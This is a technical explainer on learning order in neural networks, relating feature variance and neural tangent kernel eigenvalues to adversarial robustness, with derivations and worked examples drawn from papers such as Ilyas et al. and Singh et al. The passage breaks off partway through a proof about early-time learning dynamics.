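# Which features neural networks learn first, and whether those features are robust

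## Features, variance, robustness and the neural tangent kernel

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, starts from roughly random parameters. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error on the training data, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A network trained this way learns some features, meaning functions of the input that a model can use for prediction, much earlier than others. One line of research connects this order to the well-known failures of trained networks on inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice.

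The claim has three parts. Networks first learn features along which the data vary a lot. Among those features, the ones that also carry information about the label are the hardest to corrupt with small changes to the input. The same pattern appears in the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between inputs that describes how very wide networks train. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, observed this pattern for kernels on image data. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, then gave a proof for linear models, as a by-product of work on defending networks after training. In a linear model, learning order follows from variance alone, but the link to robustness needs a condition on the data that may not hold.

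### Variance and learning order in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the data, plotted as points on a plane, form a long, thin, tilted cloud centred on the origin. The covariance matrix is a two-by-two table of how much each coordinate varies and how much the two vary together. Its eigenvectors point along the cloud's long and short axes, which are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the corresponding axis. In the linear analysis, a feature is one of these directions, and its eigenvalue λ is the feature variance. Singh and colleagues apply the same construction to the activations in a network's last hidden layer, where the cloud has hundreds of axes.

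A linear model fitted to a numerical target by squared error multiplies the position along each axis by a weight and adds the results. The correct weight along an axis is that feature's signal alignment, a. Where a is zero, position along the axis carries no information about the target. Suppose the long axis has variance 4 and the short axis 0.25. A mistake in the long-axis weight increases the error more than an equal mistake in the short-axis weight, because it multiplies larger numbers. The error therefore falls more steeply in the long-axis weight, and gradient descent moves that weight further. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes 40% of the remaining gap between the weight and its correct value along the long axis, and 2.5% along the short one. Starting from zero, after ten steps the long-axis weight has reached 99% of its final value and the short-axis weight 22%.

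The model settles quickly on a weight for the long axis whether or not that axis is useful. If the axis's alignment is zero, that weight is zero.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change, within a radius Δ in a stated norm, chosen to make a model err. An ℓ2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. An ℓ∞ limit bounds the change to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by up to Δ. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, common radii are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

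These two limits permit different attacks, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and radius. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient step. It computes how the loss L changes with each pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full radius Δ in the direction that increases the loss. The perturbed input is x + Δ·sign(∇L), where the gradient is with respect to the input x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. Singh and colleagues use 40 steps of size Δ/4 for ℓ∞ attacks and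 100 steps of size Δ/5 for ℓ2. Accuracy under either attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation, since a stronger attack may exist. This caution applies most to results that use only FGSM.

Adversarial training defends against these attacks by perturbing the current training inputs at each step to raise the loss, then updating the network on the perturbed inputs. Attacks also often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed for one network fools another trained separately. This was an early hint that the cause of the vulnerability might lie partly in the data.

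### Useful features and robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the definitions that later work adapts. The label y is +1 or −1, and every feature f is scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if its expected product with the label, E[y·f(x)], is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if this expectation is still at least some positive γ when an adversary picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for each input, so that E[min y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

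Tsilivis and Kempe replace correlation with accuracy, which extends more easily to many classes. They call a feature useful if it predicts the label better than always guessing the most common one, and robust if it still predicts the label after the worst perturbation within the radius. The accuracy threshold for robustness is a matter of choice. They accept any accuracy clearly above zero, so on a two-class problem a feature can count as robust even if it does worse than random guessing under attack.

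*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives an exact formula relating the robustness of a linear feature to its variance. The feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary correlation with the label minus a penalty. For a direction with variance λ and an ℓ2 adversary that pushes the input a distance Δ along it, the penalty is Δ/√λ. The penalty grows as the variance shrinks because the same push is larger relative to the spread of the data in that direction.

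If the earlier cloud with variances 4 and 0.25 has a two-class label and Δ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 on the long axis and 1 on the short axis. Since the correlation of a unit-variance feature with a ±1 label cannot exceed 1, no feature on the short axis can be robust at this radius, however well it predicts. On the long axis, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 under attack, while a correlation of 0.1 falls to −0.15. Large variance therefore makes a feature robust only if the feature is also sufficiently correlated with the label. Singh and colleagues rank directions by a robustness score, λa², which is high only when variance and alignment are both substantial.

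Goh also plotted the principal directions of CIFAR-10's truck and frog images. The low-variance directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful yet fragile, so Goh had to build such features by combining directions. One is the sum of many weak, fragile directions, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Another mixes a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. This second feature exposes a flaw in the definition, because it counts as useful and non-robust although its only predictive ingredient is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this but answered that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results.

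### The 2019 experiments on robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues proposed and tested the idea that adversarial examples arise because ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, but that people cannot see and small perturbations can flip. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using these patterns. Earlier explanations had mostly attributed adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input space or to statistical flukes in the training sample.

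For the first experiment, they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Then, for each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its last-layer activations in the robust network nearly matched the original's. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Because the starting image had no connection with that label, the features that predicted the label in the new dataset had to be, approximately, ones the robust network used. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a normally trained network. They then trained new networks normally on each dataset and tested them on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

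| Training data and method | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robustified" images, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave a network that resisted nearly half of the attacks at the smaller radius, so vulnerability comes at least partly from the dataset and not the training procedure. Adversarial training still gave much greater robustness, though, and a network trained on robustified images did less well in a later test. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on robustified CIFAR-10 and measured 9.63% accuracy under attack at ℓ2 radius 0.5, compared with 0.39% for the same network trained on the original images.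 At ℓ∞ radius 8/255 the robustified images made almost no difference, with accuracy of 1.30% compared with 1.02%. This was not a strict replication, because they also describe making the images with a ResNet-18 trained to be robust at radius 0.25, which differs from the 2019 recipe.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave only the fragile features. They took each training image, chose a wrong target class, used 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might then be labelled "cat". In one version they drew the target at random. In the other they shifted every class to the next one, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label. Networks trained on the random version scored 63.3% on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set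 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class grouping of larger photographs. With the shifted labels, the scores were 43.7% and 64.4%. A network that had learned nothing transferable would score about 10% on CIFAR-10.

The randomly relabelled set is weaker evidence because a perturbation aimed at "cat" can add a faint trace of robust cat-like features, which a network could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy from this set. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The same classifier reached only 6.81% from the shifted set, which is below chance, so the shifted set is much better evidence that fragile features are the main source of accuracy.

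This does not show that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and that a new network cannot learn from. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability can have other sources. The dispute continues, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation.

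These experiments show that both kinds of feature exist and that standard training uses both, but they are limited as evidence about learning order because they do not relate either kind to variance, which the definition removes by rescaling every feature. The same paper's theoretical model does include variance. Its two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. This classifier divides the separation between the classes along each axis by the variance along that axis. If two axes separate the classes equally and have variances 4 and 0.25, the lower-variance axis gets sixteen times the weight. This weighting improves accuracy because the classes overlap less along that axis, but it also lets an attacker change the output a lot with a small push in that direction.

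Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, a penalised form of ℓ2 attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. They also proved that adversarial training brings the learned covariance closer to this equal spread. Together with the two-dimensional example of gradient descent, these results give the intuition behind the claim. If gradient descent fits low-variance directions last, the large weights an attacker can exploit appear late in training.

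### The neural tangent kernel

The argument so far assumes a model that is linear in its weights, which a neural network is not. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which it behaves like one. For a network f with parameters w, the NTK of two inputs is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at them:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the network's output at x. For most networks, Θ changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function and stays equal to it during training.

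Once the kernel is fixed, training with squared error amounts to kernel regression: the model predicts a new input's label by weighting its similarities to the training inputs. With training inputs X, labels Y, identity matrix I and a small learning rate η, the average prediction over random starting weights after training time t is

f(x, t) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y

The kernel matrix Θ(X, X) contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples. By time t, the model has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. A component with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long to fit. This is the same law as for the two-dimensional cloud, with the kernel matrix in place of the covariance matrix. Jacot and colleagues used it to argue for stopping training early.

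These eigenvectors have one entry per training example, not one per pixel, so they are not yet features of an input. Tsilivis and Kempe turn them into features by splitting the fully trained prediction into a sum with one term for each eigenvector v:

λ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) v vᵀ Y

Each term is an NTK eigenfeature. Because each eigenfeature is itself a function of the input, they could measure its accuracy and attack it separately. They observed that eigenfeatures with large eigenvalues tend to be robust.

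How much of this carries over to a practical network depends on how the network trains. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the NTK stays nearly fixed. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this case is appealing because, for a sufficiently wide network, a convex problem with a well-developed theory approximates a highly non-convex one. In the feature-learning regime, or rich training, the NTK changes substantially, and the features change with it. Researchers then work with the empirical NTK, computed from an actual finite network at a given moment of training. Tsilivis and Kempe point out that networks of ordinary proportions, trained with large learning rates, leave the kernel regime. The eigenfeatures of such networks change during training, so a theorem about a fixed kernel does not establish what these networks learn first.

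### Four senses of "robust"

Papers on learning order use "robust" in at least four senses. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst perturbation within a given radius. Corruption robustness is accuracy under natural degradations such as noise, blur or fog. Robustness to label noise means a model still learns the right rule when some training labels are wrong. Robustness to changed data means a model keeps working when the test inputs come from a different source than the training inputs, for example when a class no longer appears against its usual background.

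These senses of robustness can overlap. Ilyas and colleagues discuss earlier arguments that tie adversarial robustness to robustness under suitably scaled random noise. But a feature can also be robust in one sense and not in another. A background that varies a great deal and predicts the label in the training set may be very hard to flip with a small perturbation, yet it stops being a reliable predictor when the background changes. A result in one sense is therefore not evidence for another unless someone has tested the connection, so each result below is labeled with the sense it concerns. The proof by Singh and colleagues, the kernel observation and the 2019 experiments all concern adversarial robustness.

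## Proof for linear models: learning order and robustness

Singh and colleagues study a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, h(x) = βᵀφ(x). The map φ turns an input into a list of numbers, such as its raw pixels or the activations of a network's last hidden layer, and β holds the weights after full training. Each class is a separate numerical target, so we can analyze one output at a time. Let Σ be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training data, with eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The signal alignment of direction i is aᵢ = βᵀuᵢ.

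Σ is a covariance matrix only if the features average to zero, and Singh and colleagues do not subtract the mean. Last-layer activations in common image networks are never negative, so their average is usually above zero, and λᵢ includes the squared average activation along uᵢ as well as the variance.

### How quickly each weight reaches its final value

Gradient descent starts with all weights b at zero and minimises half the mean squared error. At the fully trained weights β the gradient is zero, which makes the gradient at any other b equal to Σ(b − β). One step with learning rate η is therefore

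b⁽ᵗ⁾ = b⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − ηΣ(b⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ − β)

Along an eigenvector, multiplying by Σ just means multiplying by λᵢ. The gap between the current weight and aᵢ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλᵢ at every step, whatever happens in the other directions. The gap starts at aᵢ, so after t steps it is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗaᵢ, and the weight is

bᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ) aᵢ

This is essentially their Proposition 5.1. The fraction in front of aᵢ depends on the variance, the learning rate and the number of steps. Alignment determines how much there is to learn along a direction but doesn't affect how fast the fraction grows.

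Directions with higher variance are always learned faster if the learning rate η is at most 1/λ, where λ is the largest variance. With a larger η, the weight along the highest-variance direction overshoots its target at each step. If ηλ = 1.9, the gap between the weight and its target changes sign each time and shrinks by only 10%, so this direction can be learned last.

Here, the directions learned "first" are the ones that move faster, since every direction with non-zero alignment starts moving at step one. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, derive the same formula and describe the model as learning its components simultaneously.

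When labels are noisy, the aᵢ in the formula includes some fitted noise, because it comes from fitting the training sample. For ordinary least squares with n examples and noise variance σ², the error in aᵢ has variance σ²/(nλᵢ). The final weight is therefore least reliable in the low-variance directions, which gradient descent fits last.

### A lower bound on robustness

Like Ilyas and colleagues, Singh and colleagues measure robustness by the average product of target and output under the worst perturbation, here an ℓ2 one. They do not rescale the features to unit variance, so λ stays in the result:

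s(f) = E[ min y·βᵀf(x̃) ], with the minimum over all x̃ within Δ of x

Here f is a modified version of the features, f = Mφ for some matrix M. If M projects onto uᵢ, the model keeps only direction i.

Their Theorem 3.2 bounds this quantity from below by splitting it into what the feature is worth without an attack and what the attack can take away. Suppose that y = βᵀφ(x) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². The value without an attack is then exactly βᵀΣMβ. To bound the damage, suppose that φ never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. A push of length Δ moves the features by at most LΔ, M and β magnify that by at most their norms, and the average size of y is at most √(σ² + βᵀΣβ). Together,

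s(f) ≥ βᵀΣMβ − LΔ·‖M‖·‖β‖·√(σ² + βᵀΣβ)

When M projects onto one eigenvector, βᵀΣMβ equals λᵢaᵢ², which is the robustness score. When M projects onto several eigenvectors, their scores add.

Every projection has norm 1, so the subtracted term is the same whichever directions the model keeps. Maximising the bound therefore means maximising βᵀΣMβ, which is the feature's usefulness with no adversary present. By Corollary 3.6 in the paper, the directions with the highest robustness scores are also the most informative ones. This had to hold, because the bound subtracts the same amount for every choice of directions. The score λa² measures usefulness, and although it enters a valid guarantee about robustness, two directions with equal scores can differ greatly in how easily an attacker flips them.

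The theorem also assumes that the true targets equal the trained model's output plus noise. If the model has picked up a spurious pattern, that pattern counts as signal in the score.

### The exact answer for Gaussian data

If the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, the inputs have mean zero and φ leaves them unchanged, no bound is needed. The adversary's best move is to push along the model's own weight vector, in whichever direction opposes y. For a model that keeps only direction i, Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a robust score of

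λᵢaᵢ² − Δ·|aᵢ|·√(2/π)·√(σ² + Σⱼλⱼaⱼ²)

(The paper's main text prints the constant as 2/π, but the derivation gives √(2/π), about 0.8.) The penalty now includes |aᵢ|, because a larger weight turns the same push into a larger change of output. Dividing by |aᵢ| shows that the score is positive only if

λᵢ|aᵢ| > Δ·√(2/π)·√(σ² + Σⱼλⱼaⱼ²)

The right-hand side is the same for every direction, and the condition is another form of Goh's. It requires a direction's correlation with the target to exceed about 0.8Δ/√λᵢ, whereas Goh's formula for a ±1 label has Δ/√λᵢ. The 0.8 appears because the mean absolute value of a zero-mean Gaussian target is about 0.8 times its standard deviation.

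Variance affects robustness in a way that λa² does not capture. Take two directions without noise, one with variance 4 and alignment 1, the other with variance 0.25 and alignment 4. Both have λa² = 4, but at Δ = 0.5 their exact robust scores are 2.87 and −0.51. The low-variance direction needs a weight four times as large to be equally useful, so a perturbation of the same size changes the output four times as much.

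### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a paper. The earlier cloud has variances 4 and 0.25, with η = 0.1, and both axes now have alignment 1. A third direction has variance 9 and alignment 0, and Δ = 0.5 with no noise. The target then has variance 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so the threshold for λ|a| is 0.5 × 0.798 × 2.06 = 0.82.

| Variance λ | Alignment a | Share of final weight after 10 steps | λa² | Exact robust score |
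|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | (final weight is zero) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.4% | 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 22% | 0.25 | −0.57 |

The variance-9 direction neither improves accuracy nor helps the attacker. It ranks below the variance-0.25 direction on λa² but above it on the exact score, because a useless direction that the model ignores does less harm than a fragile one that it uses.

Stopping at step 10 instead of training to convergence lowers the whole predictor's score on clean inputs from 4.25 to 4.03 and raises its score under attack from 3.09 to 3.19. This happens because at step 10 the predictor has not yet learned most of its weight on fragile features.

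The robust scores of single directions do not add up to the score of the whole predictor, because the attacker must divide one budget of length Δ between the two informative directions. The sum is 3.18 − 0.57 = 2.61, while the whole predictor scores 3.09. For the same reason, a small weight on a fragile direction can raise the robust score. Along the training path, the robust score peaks at 3.22 around step 17, when the variance-0.25 direction has reached 35% of its final weight, compared with 3.18 when that direction is removed.

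The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Corollary 3.4 in the paper considers projections onto any K-dimensional subspace, not only those spanned by eigenvectors of Σ. The best choice is then the top K eigenvectors of a different matrix, ½(ββᵀΣ + Σββᵀ). The ranking by λa² holds only if the search is limited to the eigenvectors of Σ, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. For K = 1 in the example, the best direction has a clean score of 4.96, higher than the 4.25 of the full, perfectly accurate model, because it raises the weight on the variance-4 direction from the correct value of 1 to 1.21. The score uses the product of target and output, so it rewards outputs that are too large, whereas an error measure would penalise them.

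### Does stopping early make a linear model more robust?

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use an error measure. They assume Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, follow gradient descent in the limit of small steps, and compute the average squared difference between the attacked prediction and the correct noise-free value. For weights w, true weights β and an ℓ2 adversary, this adversarial error is

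D² + Δ²‖w‖² + 2·√(2/π)·Δ·D·‖w‖, where D² = Σᵢλᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢ)²

D² is the ordinary error. The other terms are the damage from the attack, which grows with the length of the weight vector.

In the worked example, where Δ = 0.5, the adversarial error is higher with early stopping (0.73 at step 10) than at convergence (0.50). Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the true weights minimize this error for any Δ up to √(2/π)·‖β‖/√(Σᵢaᵢ²/λᵢ), which is 0.55 here. At Δ = 1, early stopping does help, with an error of 2.00 at convergence, 1.82 at step 10 and 1.77 at step 4. The gain in the robust score from 3.09 to 3.19 is real under that score's definition, but it should not be taken as evidence that an early-stopped model predicts better under attack.

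Beyond the threshold radius, the fully trained model can be worse than the best linear model by an arbitrarily large factor. Their main positive result is that, for every ℓ2 radius, some point on the gradient descent path has an adversarial error within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest that any linear model can achieve. The proof uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights to ordinary least squares. Earlier work had shown that the best model under ℓ2 attack is a ridge solution, and stopping gradient descent at time t behaves, up to a constant, like ridge regression with a penalty proportional to 1/t.

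This depends heavily on the attack being limited in ℓ2 distance. Scetbon and Dohmatob also give a two-dimensional counterexample in which the attacker can move one coordinate further than the other. In one instance, the true weights are 0.1 and 1, and the attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. Dropping the first coordinate would barely reduce accuracy and would remove most of the vulnerability. But the coordinates have equal variance, so gradient descent learns them at the same speed and only reaches scaled-down copies of the true weights. By the formula above, adapted to this attack, the best point on its path has an adversarial error of 0.91, while the model that ignores the first coordinate has 0.04. As the imbalance grows, the ratio between these errors grows without limit. Rescaling the data to match the attack before training restores the factor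 of 1.6862, but requires knowing the attack in advance.

In the ℓ2 case too, early stopping and the robustness score can rank directions differently. Singh and colleagues suggest that stopping early could replicate their test-time defence, which projects a trained model onto its highest-scoring directions. Their formula supports this only when ranking directions by score, λa², gives the same order as ranking them by variance, λ. A direction with variance 4 and alignment 1 scores 4, while one with variance 1 and alignment 3 scores 9. Gradient descent learns the first direction faster, but the projection would select the second ahead of it.

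### Two layers change the order

Adding a second layer of weights, with no nonlinearity between the layers, leaves the set of functions that the model can represent unchanged, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. It does change how gradient descent moves through them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case. They break the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength s. If p and q are the weights that the two layers give to a mode, the network's overall weight for it is their product, and

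τ·dp/dt = q(s − pq),  τ·dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer's rate of change is multiplied by the other layer's weight. When both are near zero, almost nothing happens for a long time. The product then rises steeply and levels off at s. If p and q start equal, with a small product ε, reaching within ε of the final value takes a time of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). A mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

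The main result assumes whitened inputs, which vary equally in all directions, so every λ is 1 and s is the size of the alignment. On such data, a one-layer model learns all directions at the same speed, while the two-layer network learns the best-aligned ones first. In an appendix, Saxe and colleagues extend the equations to inputs with unequal variances, as long as the directions of input variation coincide with the input directions of the modes. The strength s is then λ|a|, the variance times the size of the alignment.

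Suppose one mode has variance 4 and alignment 1, and another has variance 1 and alignment 8, so their strengths are 4 and 8. A one-layer model reduces its error on the variance-4 mode four times as fast. A two-layer network that starts close enough to zero learns the variance-1 mode first, in about half the time it takes to learn the other.

The exact solution also requires starting weights that are small, nearly equal in the two layers and already aligned with the modes, and a learning rate small enough for continuous time to be a good approximation. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well. A network with a tanh nonlinearity did too on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expected the tanh result to depend on the problem.

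Gidel and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. They proved that as the starting weights shrink towards zero, with time rescaled to compensate, learning becomes a series of jumps in which each mode stays at zero until time 1/s and then switches on. They proved a similar result for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps when the input directions match the modes exactly. When the match is approximate, they proved only a bound on the error, and the bound grows rapidly with training time.

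They also measured how closely real datasets meet the requirement, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The mismatch was 0.028 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced-size ImageNet. The assumption that the data are whitened fit far worse, with a mismatch of about 0.7 on all three.

A network with a single output has only one mode, so if several directions of unequal variance carry information about that output, they cannot each have their own switching time. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) analyses this case for data with one high-variance direction, the spike, and equal variance in all others. In the first phase of learning, the weights grow along the input-output correlation Σβ, whose component in direction i is λᵢaᵢ. In the second, they turn towards the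 true weights β.

In one of their simulations, the spike had 21 times the variance of the other directions, and the target weights β had a component of only 0.3 along it. The target was about 73 degrees away from the spike, while the direction of early growth, Σβ, was less than 9 degrees away. For most of the initial drop in the loss, the network relied mainly on a direction that makes up a small part of the correct answer. When all variances are equal, Σβ and β point the same way, so the later phase disappears.

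The same product, λᵢ|aᵢ|, must exceed the threshold in the exact Gaussian condition for robustness. In a single-output network of this kind, the early weights are therefore largest in the directions where the product exceeds the threshold by the most. The two-layer network keeps these proportions throughout early growth, whereas a one-layer model has them at its first step but immediately starts to lose them as the high-variance weights approach their final values.

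### Where the proof stops

All of these derivations assume that the features stay fixed. For a deep network, Singh and colleagues can compute λ and a from the last-layer activations after training, and the lower bound still applies. The formula for learning order does not, because φ changed during training.

The connection between variance and robustness is also weaker for hidden features. If a network multiplies one of its activations by 10 and divides the corresponding weight by 10, its output and λa² stay the same, but the variance λ rises a hundredfold and gradient descent on the last layer would learn that weight much faster. Raw inputs don't have this ambiguity, because the attacker's budget and the data share the same units. In hidden activations, a large λ may only mean that the network amplifies that direction, and then it amplifies the attacker's perturbation too. The bound doesn't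 capture these differences between directions, because its single constant L covers the worst case over all of them.

Squared error matters because it makes the gradient proportional to the remaining gap. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, its weights therefore grow without limit instead of approaching a final value aᵢ.

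The learning order depends just as much on the update rule. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction, so λᵢ alone sets how fast each direction is learned. An optimizer that divided the step in each direction by that direction's variance would learn all directions at the same speed, and practical optimizers that rescale steps can partly even out the speeds.

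## Proofs for very wide networks: what the tangent kernel implies

Training a very wide network with squared error amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The learning order proved for linear models therefore carries over. The link to robustness needs a separate argument. Singh and colleagues published one, but its bound is looser than necessary and it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, a very common kind that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

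### Fitting rates

By the closed-form solution for kernel training, the gap between predictions and labels along an eigenvector vᵢ of the kernel matrix decays at the rate ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the eigenvalue. (Tsilivis and Kempe write λ for both.) The same rate governs predictions on new inputs. With the eigenfeatures written as

fᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀY

the prediction at time t is the sum over i of (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) fᵢ(x). Each eigenfeature keeps its shape throughout training and only grows, and the ones with large eigenvalues reach full size first.

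These formulas are exact only at infinite width. For finite networks, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, rely on a theorem by Arora and colleagues. It covers two-layer ReLU networks that train only the first layer, and it gives the distance between labels and predictions after t steps, up to a small error, as

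√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢᵀY)² )

The theorem requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of training examples, which is 10²¹ for 1,000 examples. This condition is sufficient, but much smaller networks can behave the same way. Basri and colleagues found roughly the predicted rates with 4,000 hidden units and 1,001 examples.

### Eigenvalues as variances

If the gradient features of the n training inputs are the rows of a matrix G, then the NTK matrix is GGᵀ and the uncentred covariance of the gradient features is GᵀG/n. Their non-zero eigenvalues are the same except for the factor n, so λᵢ/n is the feature variance of the linear analysis. As with last-layer activations, this variance includes the squared mean. The factor n disappears from the learning rates if the loss averages over examples, as it did for the linear model, instead of summing.

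The eigenfeature also has a simple form in these terms. In the space of gradients, its direction is uᵢ = Gᵀvᵢ/√λᵢ, and the component of the fully trained weights along that direction, the signal alignment, is

aᵢ = vᵢᵀY/√λᵢ

Putting this into the robustness score, variance times squared alignment, gives (λᵢ/n)·aᵢ² = (vᵢᵀY)²/n. The eigenvalue cancels, so for NTK eigenfeatures the score measures only how much of the training labels a component accounts for. The score therefore does not explain why Tsilivis and Kempe observed the robust eigenfeatures at the top of the spectrum in image data.

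### Why low frequencies come first

When the training inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs. Multiplying a set of values around the circle by the kernel matrix therefore replaces each value with a weighted sum of all the values, where each weight depends only on the angle between the two positions. If the values form a wave cos(kθ), which completes k cycles around the circle, the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant. The waves are therefore eigenvectors, and the constants are their eigenvalues. Fast waves generally have small eigenvalues because their peaks and troughs nearly cancel in the sum. The same argument holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of these waves, as the eigenvectors.

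Basri and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for two-layer ReLU networks with biases (adjustable constants added to each unit's input). On the circle, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² for large k, so the time needed to learn a wave grows as k². In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved that the non-zero eigenvalues fall as k⁻ᵖ for inputs on the unit sphere in p dimensions, when the network has no biases and both layers are trained. Learning time therefore grows as k² on the circle, as before, and as k³ on an ordinary sphere. Basri and colleagues measured training times that grew at close to these powers in both two-layer and deeper networks.

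Frequency here means how rapidly the output changes as the input moves, not how fine the detail in an image is. For example, a linear function that responds to a fine checkerboard pattern has frequency 1.

Without biases, these networks cannot learn some low-frequency functions. Both papers show that the eigenvalues for k = 3, 5, 7 and all higher odd frequencies are then exactly zero, so the networks can learn cos(4θ) but cannot represent cos(3θ). Adding biases fixes this. The waves are eigenvectors only when the inputs are spread evenly over the circle or sphere, and images are not.

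### Early training as linear regression

When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, all linear functions of the input that pass through zero have the same eigenvalue, so the network learns them at the same rate. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the eigenvalues depend on the variance in each direction, so the network learns some of these functions faster than others. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a result for this case without requiring enormous width, in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*.

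Their main theorem concerns a two-layer network that trains only its first layer. The inputs have d dimensions, a mean of zero and an average variance of 1 per dimension, and the variance in any direction is at most a fixed constant. After whitening, the coordinates must be independent and have no heavy tails. The width and the number of examples must each be at least of order d¹⁺ᵅ, for some α between 0 and 1/4. The labels must be bounded but can follow any rule.

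Under these conditions, the network and a linear model trained at the same learning rate η make nearly the same predictions for about the first c·d·log(d)/η steps, where c is a constant. With high probability, the average squared difference between their predictions on the training data is at most on the order of a negative power of the dimension d, so the match improves as d grows. This holds even if the network is much narrower than the number of examples, and even if it later leaves the kernel regime.

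The proof compares two matrices. At the random starting weights, the first layer's NTK matrix is close to

(ζ²XXᵀ + ν²11ᵀ)/d

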